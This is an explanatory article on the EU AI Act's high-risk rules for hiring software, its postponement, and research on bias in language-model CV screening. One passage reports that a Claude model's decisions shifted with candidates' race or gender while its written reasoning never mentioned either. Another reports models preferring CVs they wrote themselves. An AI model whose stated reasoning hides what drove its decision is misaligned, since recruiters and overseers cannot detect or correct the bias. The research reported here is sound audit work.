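# Recruitment AI under the EU AI Act: high-risk classification and bias testing

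## What is the EU AI Act, and what are its basic terms and dates?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended and adopted it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national laws to implement it.

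In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act for the first time. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include most software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Commentary from before July 2026 therefore gives outdated dates and, in places, outdated article numbers.

### Sorting by risk

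The Act sets different rules for different uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The second level is high-risk systems. The third is limited-risk systems, whose makers and users mainly have to disclose information to people, for instance that they are talking to a machine. The fourth level covers all other systems, and the Act sets no rules for them. The Commission says most AI systems fall into the third or fourth level.

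The Act allows companies to sell "high-risk" AI systems, and employers to use them, if they meet its requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight. A use that meets these requirements can still break data protection or equality law, which also apply.

Hiring software can be high-risk only if it is an AI system, which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Not all hiring software meets this definition. Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Article 6(1) concerns products already subject to EU safety law, such as a surgical robot with an AI safety component. Hiring software falls under Article 6(2), which makes a system high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

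Point 4 of Annex III deals with employment. Point 4(a), as quoted on the European Commission's *Employment* page, covers "AI systems intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(2) classifies the systems listed in the annex as high-risk. Chapter III of the Act then sets requirements for these systems in Section 2 and obligations for the companies that make and use them in Section 3. The only exemption, in Article 6(3), is for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision.

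The Commission must review the list in Annex III every year. It may add, amend or remove uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new law.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that scores job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. It sells the tool to a supermarket chain, whose recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview. The firm is the provider, meaning the party that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A recruitment agency that ran the tool on the chain's behalf would also be a deployer. If the chain's own engineers had built the tool for in-house use, the chain would be both provider and deployer.

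Providers have much heavier duties than deployers. Under Article 25(1), however, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that buys a tool for summarising contracts and reconfigures it to rank job applicants risks taking on a provider's obligations.

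Classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions for use, technical documentation, sales brochures and the provider's public statements are all evidence of that purpose. If the provider's website promises to "find your top five candidates", that promise counts toward the classification. The provider makes the initial assessment, and national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, supervise it.

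Makers of multi-purpose software have the most reason to worry about high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote a high-risk use, which seems hard to dispute. It would also treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose when the provider presents the system as useful across many contexts and does not consistently exclude those uses, in particular if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. On this reading, a general office assistant could count as a recruitment system because its maker never ruled out recruitment.

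A provider could argue, with some support from the text of the Act, that the draft wrongly brings foreseeability into the definition of intended purpose. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, while foreseeability belongs to a separate definition in Article 3(13), on reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. The Commission would probably answer that a company that advertises software as good for everything has in effect stated an intention that includes hiring. The dispute doesn't affect the CV-ranking tool, because its maker sells it only for recruitment.

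### The laws already in place: data protection and equality

Two older bodies of EU law apply to hiring software regardless of its class under the AI Act. The first is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of information about identifiable people. A CV and the score a tool gives it are both personal data, so the software firm and the supermarket chain each need a legal ground to process them. Article 2(7) of the AI Act keeps these rules in force, with narrow exceptions.

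The GDPR is stricter about some kinds of information. Article 9(1) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) apply the ban and its exceptions to online platforms, which the EU regulates through the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Board brings together the national data protection authorities. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer may hold applicants' dates of birth under the ordinary rules but must meet one of the exceptions before it records their ethnic origin.

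The other body of law consists of the EU's equality directives, which member states have written into their national law. They forbid discrimination in access to employment on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of one of these characteristics. A tool that marked down every CV with a woman's first name would be a clear example.

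Indirect discrimination, which is harder to see, occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer has no objective justification for it. For example, the supermarket chain's tool might lower the score for any gap in employment. The rule applies to every CV, but where women take most of the parental leave, more women than men will miss out on an interview because of it. Whether the chain has broken the law then depends on whether it can justify the rule.

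These two bodies of law conflict when someone wants to test a tool for bias. To find out whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, the tester would ordinarily want to know which applicants belong to it, but the GDPR gives that information its strictest protection. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the AI Omnibus added, provides a narrow exception that allows such data to be used for bias testing.

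### When the rules apply

The Act takes effect in stages. The table lists the dates that matter for hiring and the nearby dates that readers most often confuse with them.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with almost no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and definitions; the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on governance and most penalties |
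| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, including most disclosure duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |
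| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The AI Omnibus postponed the date for recruitment by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Section 1 contains Article 6, so in December 2026 the classification of the CV-ranking tool has no legal consequences yet. The firm may sell the tool and the chain may use it without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. The requirement that certain deployers carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system also applies from 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

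On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced that it had chosen the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), identifies that topic as recruitment using AI. Employers can therefore expect data protection authorities to ask about their hiring tools under the GDPR before the AI Act's duties begin.

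If a high-risk system is marketed or put into service before the high-risk rules apply, the Act applies to its operators only if the system later undergoes "significant changes" in its design (Article 111(2), as amended). For hiring tools, the cut-off is 2 December 2027, though the Commission's draft guidelines still give the old date, 2 August 2026. Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus, part of its explanatory preamble, adds that the date the first unit is marketed or put into service counts as the date for the whole type and model. If a software firm lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it may keep selling the same tool to new employers in 2029 and beyond without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same.

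How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. The recital refers to units, types and models, which suits a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory, but hiring software changes constantly. A firm may retrain its ranking model on new data several times a year, and neither the article nor the recital settles whether retraining alone changes the design. Under a strict reading, most commercial tools would come under the Act within a year or two of the cut-off, while under a lenient one some could stay outside it indefinitely.

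Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This deadline covers an applicant-ranking tool made for city councils, but not the same firm's unchanged tool for supermarkets.

### Why the legislators postponed the duties

The legislators gave their reasons in recitals 2 and 40 of the AI Omnibus. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. Without them, compliance would have cost more than expected, and the legislators warned that member states might have applied the rules unevenly. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without such a standard, the provider of a CV-ranking tool must work out for itself what the law's general wording requires, and the authorities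 may disagree with its interpretation.

The standards for high-risk systems are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

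The objection to the delay is that it leaves job applicants without protection for longer. An applicant whom a ranking tool rejects in the spring of 2027 has none of the protection that the original timetable would have given. In recital 2 the legislators described their aim as easing compliance without reducing the level of protection. This is a fair description of the content of the duties. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) told clients that the underlying obligations remain unchanged and take considerable time to build. But the delay also moves the cut-off for older systems, so every hiring tool that reaches the market during the sixteen-month delay now qualifies for the lenient regime of Article 111(2). Late standards explain why firms needed more time to comply, but not obviously why tools launched during the extra time should escape the duties afterwards. Recital 39 does offer one ground,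 that providers need sufficient time and clear rules.

### The Commission's guidelines and the Court of Justice

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems. The Commission missed the initial deadline of February 2026. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that it released a draft on 19 May. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final text, but the Commission had not adopted one by early December, and the draft's examples and paragraph numbers may still change.

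Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. The draft states this and reserves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the Court of Justice of the European Union. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow the guidelines. A provider that departs from them may therefore have to defend its own reading before an authority that starts from the Commission's. The Court can rule only when a case reaches it, and a dispute over point 4(a) is unlikely to get there until some time after the duties begin in December 2027.

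## Why does the Act treat hiring as high-risk, and does the evidence support it?

The AI Omnibus postponed the duties for recruitment systems but left recruitment on the high-risk list. The legislators explained why they had listed it in recital 57 of the Act. They wrote that AI used in employment may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. They also wrote that it may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities, or people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations, and that it may undermine the rights to privacy and data protection.

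In its draft guidelines, the European Commission adds two reasons specific to hiring. Recruitment is the main way into the labour market, so a hiring decision can shape a whole career. Applicants are also in a weak position with recruiters, because employers have more power and a great deal of information about the candidates, the job and the market.

### The Charter rights at stake

The legislators' reasons correspond to rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties. Recital 57 cites no articles of the Charter, but most of its reasons are easy to match to one. Career prospects, livelihoods and entry to the labour market fall under Article 15(1), the right to work and to pursue a freely chosen occupation. Discrimination falls under Article 21(1), which covers every group the recital names, and Article 23 also requires equality between women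 and men in employment. Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data.

No article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights specifically addresses unequal power and information. The closest are Article 8(2), which gives people the right to see data held about them, and Article 47, the right to an effective remedy. An applicant who doesn't know that a ranking tool placed her 400th can hardly contest the ranking. The Commission takes its argument about power from recital 44 of the Act, which concerns emotion recognition, and says in a footnote that the same reasoning applies to other AI used in employment.

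Privacy is the weakest reason for treating hiring as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page and the recital both tie the privacy concern to systems that monitor performance and behaviour, which affect people who already have the job. The draft guidelines quote the recital with an ellipsis at this point, which makes the concern seem to extend to recruitment. A tool that searches applicants' social media accounts does raise questions under Articles 7 and 8, but the recital's privacy argument mainly supports the neighbouring entry, point 4(b), on managing workers.

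Most of these reasons apply equally to human recruiters, who also control access to jobs and know more than the applicant. They explain why a bad hiring decision does serious harm, but not why a decision made with AI should be regulated more strictly than one made without it. The claim about discrimination, however, concerns how AI systems behave, and researchers can test it.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

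The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already listed AI for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Its examples were advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests. The final text of point 4(a) refers to *targeted* job advertisements instead of vacancies in general, and it drops the reference to interviews or tests.

Neither the Parliament nor the Council tried to remove hiring from the list in Annex III. Under the 2021 proposal, every system on that list would have been high-risk automatically, but during the negotiations they added the exemption in Article 6(3).

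### How a paired-CV test works

A hiring system can learn to discriminate in more than one way. If its developer trains it on an employer's past decisions, it may learn to repeat any discrimination in them. Amazon trained an internal tool on past applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it marked down women. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of general text, which contain stereotypes about who does which job. Employers can now use such a model to screen CVs without training it on their own data.

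Researchers use the paired-CV test to find out whether a system treats groups differently. They make two copies of one CV that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name suggesting that the applicant is, for example, Black or White. An employer or a model assesses both copies for the same vacancy. If one group's copies do better over thousands of pairs, that signal must be the cause, since nothing else was changed.

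In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on 14 language models from eight companies. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

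With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the two copies got the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, only the White name got a yes in 953 and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024 in total, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different answers. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the counts 953 and 443. It comes to about 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand times.

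Names are an imperfect signal, because they also suggest income, education and citizenship. Models also react to changes unrelated to the candidate, so *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) measured how much a model's ranking moved after harmless edits to CVs, such as swapping random characters or replacing line breaks with spaces. Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a nameless copy of each CV as a control, and found that one Gemini model scored a weak CV lower when it had either a man's or a woman's name, while one Claude model scored a strong CV higher when it had either.

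### The direction of the bias has changed

In 2024 the evidence fitted the recital well. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added 120 names to 554 CVs and checked which names' CVs came closest to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, female-associated names did so in only 11.1%, and Black male names fared worst.

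The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, not White applicants' chance of selection or a measure of the typical gap. The group favoured in most tests could also switch when Wilson and Caliskan changed how they matched names by frequency in ordinary text. Part of the apparent racial bias may therefore be an effect of name rarity, which could still disadvantage applicants with rare names.

Among the later chat models that Gao and colleagues tested, however, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. The thirteen others, released in 2024 or later, showed either no clear racial gap or a preference for Black names, which reached 3.01 points in a small Llama model from Meta. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with complete results favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial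 or gender gap.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations of models, and suspect that the companies' later training against bias caused it. That may well be right, but only one model represents the earlier generation. Their prompt also gave the models only the employer, job title, location and date of the advertisement, without a description of the work.

Prompts that resemble real hiring can produce larger racial and gender gaps in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added context an employer might well include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed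 by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. One Mistral model's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points under the same instructions against bias.

Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from the Meta careers page they had used, suspecting that these phrases caused the gap, but the gap remained. Membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university had a similar effect to names on otherwise anonymous CVs. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias.

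Not all recent studies find gaps in favour of women and minorities. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders in each of six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and describe the candidate, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

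Names, honorifics and pronouns explained only part of that difference. The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues held the wording constant on 300 CVs, a male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in every case. If women do describe themselves in less assertive terms, a model could give them lower pay estimates without reacting to their sex, which is closer to indirect discrimination.

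Bias can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. The wording of the advertisement can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six freely downloadable models played job seekers and rated their interest in a vacancy. When the advertisement contained coded exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men.

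So the recital's phrase about historical patterns of discrimination fits only some systems. A model that favours women for interviews isn't repeating a historical pattern in most occupations, but it still treats men less favourably because of their sex, which EU equality law also generally forbids. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but an employer could hardly claim to have adopted such a policy if it didn't know that its software favoured women. The experiments support a broader concern, that an applicant's group can affect the result and that the size and direction of the effect are hard to predict.

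### A preference for AI-written CVs

Some models also prefer CVs they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started from 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common. They had seven models produce their own versions, then choose between versions of the same CV. Most of the models preferred their own text to the human original, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for quality. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, and the results were more mixed when a model chose between its own text and another model's.

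Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs unaided. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV, or having several models vote, reduced the bias toward CVs written with the same model by 17% to 63%.

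Equality law does not protect people for writing their own CVs. An employer would have a problem under that law only if the people who avoid AI tools were disproportionately from a protected group, such as older applicants. The recital's concern about careers and livelihoods still applies, because a qualified person loses an interview for a reason unrelated to the job. Xu and colleagues warn that the style of the dominant models could become entrenched among applicants over several rounds of hiring.

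In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), researchers had language models write CVs in German, then anonymised the CVs and neutralised the gendered words. The applicant's gender remained strongly recoverable from the text, while ethnicity left only weak traces. Screening software may therefore still detect an applicant's gender even if the employer deletes names first.

### Do recruiters correct the software?

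Most of these experiments tested the model alone, but many employers leave the decision to a person who sees the model's recommendation. A biased tool would do much less harm if recruiters noticed and corrected its biased recommendations, but two large experiments suggest that they usually don't.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the decisions of 528 participants recruited in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

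Participants had no AI recommendations in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations that Wilson and colleagues had made up, with varying degrees of bias. The moderate levels of bias either matched what the team had measured in real embedding models or reversed it. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations that favoured White candidates | Probability that participants favoured White candidates |
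|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| 0% | 9% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

Participants departed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was total, and even then only slightly. The advice could still strongly influence participants who said afterwards that it was poor or hadn't mattered to them. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

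One fairly innocent reason participants followed the advice is that Wilson and colleagues had deliberately chosen qualified CVs of nearly equal quality, so participants lost nothing by following it and had little else to go on. Few of them were likely to be professional recruiters, and a recruiter with a clear favourite might resist a bad recommendation more often. But large applicant pools contain many people of similar merit, where the recommendation may well decide who gets an interview.

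Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, published in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team belonged to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In the hiring part, the "applicants" were people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers. The professionals saw twelve pairs of them, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly.

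Gaudeul and colleagues compared three groups of professionals. The first decided alone, the second had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair system's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

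The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and could overrule neutral advice to choose them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Participants saw only a few personal details and a score, which is much less information than a CV provides, so the size of the effects may not carry over to ordinary recruitment. This limitation less easily explains why a warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice.

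These results count against relying on human review as the main safeguard. The European Commission likewise says in its draft guidelines that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who develop, sell and use such systems, including in employment. The news service Agence Europe reports that there were 38 interviews, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (*European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*). Providers were generally aware of the risks to privacy and equal treatment, but FRA described their countermeasures as fragmented and unproven, and said that many still relied on human oversight. Thirty-eight interviews across five sectors cannot show how common this reliance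 is among makers of hiring tools.

### How human recruiters compare

Recruiters discriminate even without software. The best evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers send paired applications to real vacancies and count the replies. Keita and colleagues summarise the main results. In 2021, Quillian and Midtbøen reviewed more than 140 such studies in 30 countries and found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. Lippens and colleagues (2023) pooled nearly all the experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and found that candidates with disabilities and older candidates faced discrimination at least as severe as that faced by candidates with recognisable ethnic characteristics.

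In an experiment in five European countries, Di Stasio and colleagues (2021) found discrimination against applicants from countries with large Muslim populations. The audits of language models provide little evidence about these applicants because most compare Black and White Americans. The study by Keita and colleagues, which includes Arab names, is an exception.

The figures for people and for models are hard to compare because the same gap in percentage points can be a large or small relative advantage, depending on how many candidates succeed overall. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found a gap of about 3.2 percentage points between White and Black names. Only about 6.5% of the applications with Black names got a reply, so applications with White names got 50% more replies. If a model selected half of all candidates with Black names, the same 3.2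 points would be an advantage of about 6%. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found within large American employers. That is true in percentage points, but it doesn't show whether the model or the employers discriminated more.

A seller of hiring software could still argue that the Act burdens the wrong party. The newest OpenAI model in Gao and colleagues' audit showed no significant gap, while human recruiters have kept discriminating for decades. Software is also much easier to test and repair. A firm can run 24,000 pairs through a model before anyone applies for a job, which it cannot do with its recruiters. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias from four models by altering their internal workings. They found the numerical pattern that distinguishes, for example, male from female candidates, and moved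 every candidate to the midpoint between the two. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

This is a serious objection, and the experiments don't rule out that a well-tested tool would treat applicants more fairly than the recruiters it assists. But it only supports using tools that someone has tested and repaired. Karvonen and Marks worked on models whose internals are open to anyone, whereas an employer that rents a closed model depends on the provider to test and repair it. A high-risk classification requires the provider to do the testing, which some providers would otherwise skip.

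### One system and many employers

Another answer to the objection is that when many employers use the same tool, it can shut the same applicants out of all of them. Suppose that the same people apply to twenty employers, each of which interviews one applicant in ten. If the employers decide independently, an average applicant has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting no interview at all. If they all use a tool that ranks the applicants in the same order every time, the same tenth of applicants get all the interviews and the other 90% get none, although the total number of interviews is unchanged.

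When many employers use the same hiring tool, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. This can do harm even when the tool's average bias is smaller than a typical recruiter's. A person rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but employers that share a tool may all reject the same person. Products from competing vendors may also share faults, because a few companies supply most of the leading language models.

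The example is exaggerated, for two reasons. First, human prejudice is also correlated across employers, which is why field experiments find the same groups at a disadvantage in country after country. Second, employers don't all use a tool in the same way. Karvonen and Marks got different gaps from the same model when they changed the company description or the selection rule, although the gaps always favoured the same groups. The harm from a shared tool therefore depends on how similar the employers' settings and vacancies are, which none of these experiments measured.

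In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's software, so any bias in its screening tools could affect applicants to many large employers.

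The comparison with human recruiters matters less in law than in the debate, because the Commission doesn't have to show that AI performs worse than the people it assists before adding a use to Annex III. Under Article 7(2), it must consider, among other things, how severe the harm could be, how far people depend on the outcome and whether they are in a weaker position than the deployer. It must also consider the likely benefits, so evidence that AI reduces discrimination would be relevant.

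### What laboratory tests leave out

None of these experiments tested a commercial hiring product as an employer uses it. A vendor may add its own scoring rules, remove names or fine-tune the model on hiring data, any of which could reduce or increase the bias. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan wrote that they knew of no external audit of AI screening tools for racial or gender bias, because most of the products are closed to outsiders. The closest example they cited was a 2021 audit conducted with a vendor's cooperation, which found no adverse impact but relied on assumptions that make the result hard to generalise.

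The models also change quickly. The newest one in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, and several of the studies tested models that are years old. Some employers may still use those older models because they are cheap, so the findings still have some value, but they are weak evidence about a tool that a vendor has since rebuilt on a newer model.

Most research on the groups named in recital 57 concerns race and gender, and it mostly uses American names and English CVs. Wilson and Caliskan cite one study of disability, in which ChatGPT ranked CVs that mentioned a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. The recital also names age and sexual orientation, but these audits rarely cover either. For those groups, the case for classifying hiring AI as high-risk depends more on what researchers know about human employers than on evidence about AI.

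The design of the paired-CV test also limits what it can detect. Both CVs have identical qualifications and careers, so the test detects only a reaction to the signal that the researchers varied. If the supermarket chain's ranking tool marks down every gap in employment, both CVs lose the same number of points and the test shows no difference, even if the rule denies interviews to more women than men.

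Applicants' accounts can point to a problem but not identify its cause. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, describes interviews with affected people in seven European countries for a research project on algorithmic hiring. Many interviewees had received only automated rejections, often outside working hours, despite being qualified. A rejection at three in the morning suggests that no one read the application, but it doesn't show that the software discriminated, since the software may have rejected thousands of other people at the same moment for the same reason. To find out, someone would have to compare selection rates across groups of actual applicants.

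## When is placing a job advertisement high-risk?

Selection rates count only people who applied, so they leave out anyone who never learned of the vacancy, although the effect on that person is much the same as a rejection. Similarly, the European Commission explains that point 4(a) mentions targeted job advertisements because software that tailors an advertisement to certain groups determines who finds out about a vacancy.

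In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats recruitment as starting when an employer identifies and attracts potential applicants and ending with a contract, if there is one. Recruitment includes searching databases for candidates and approaching people informally before any procedure opens.

### The Feryn judgment

The Commission supports this reading with two judgments in which the Court of Justice applied equality law at the same early stage. The older is *Feryn* (C-54/07), from 2008. Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, was looking for fitters when one of its directors said publicly that it would not hire immigrants, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The Court held that the statement was direct discrimination, since it was likely to dissuade some people from applying.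 The statement also created a presumption that Feryn's hiring practice was discriminatory, which the company had to rebut.

The second judgment (C-507/18), from 2020, concerned an Italian lawyer who said on the radio that he would not hire gay people. His firm had no recruitment under way or planned, but the Court held that equality law could still apply if the link between his remarks and the firm's hiring was more than hypothetical. The Commission cites both cases to support the point that discrimination doesn't require a formal recruitment procedure. The Italian case supports this more directly, because Feryn was already looking for fitters.

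The comparison with advertising software is imperfect. Feryn made its policy public, so potential applicants knew what the company thought of them and could decide whether to apply anyway. A woman who never sees an advertisement for mechanics does not get that choice. She also has no way of noticing that software left her out of the audience, and the employer may not know either.

### What counts as a targeted job advertisement

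Point 4(a) covers only "targeted" advertisements, and the Commission would narrow that term. The advertisement would have to show that the employer is actively looking for candidates for a concrete vacancy. Employer branding, which presents a company as a good place to work, would be excluded if it does not relate to a vacancy in practice.

Contextual advertising also falls outside the high-risk category. The software chooses where to place the advertisement, such as on a particular website, based only on the content there, without using information about visitors. Anyone who opens the page can see the advertisement.

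An advertisement may also fall outside the term if its audience follows directly from objective requirements of the job. The Commission counts only requirements without which a candidate may be unable to do the work, not merely desirable qualities. A supermarket chain could limit an advertisement for lorry drivers to people with a lorry licence, but not to people with "energy and a fresh outlook", which might well exclude older drivers.

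If none of these exclusions applies, the system will nearly always be high-risk. A system that relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of people from their personal data, can never qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The Commission would also treat a targeting system without profiling as high-risk if it has a real effect on who can reach job openings or could cause discrimination. For example, software might use only census figures on age to choose which districts' bus-stop screens will show a vacancy. It evaluates no individual, but it could easily keep older people from seeing the vacancy.

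The order of these tests matters because profiling only blocks an exemption from a class, so the system must first fall into that class. A platform that checks whether a user holds a licence processes personal data, but if the job-requirement exclusion applies, the Act's rule on profiling does not. The draft leaves some doubt about the exclusion because it says only that such advertisements "may" fall outside the term "targeted job advertisements", and that the activities listed in point 4(a) are not exhaustive. A cautious provider would want the final guidelines to state that these advertisements fall outside point 4(a) altogether.

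The table applies the draft to four advertisements.

| Advertisement | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Social-media campaign for store managers, aimed at users by age, education and sector | High-risk | Replacing these criteria with strict job requirements, and no further selection by the platform |
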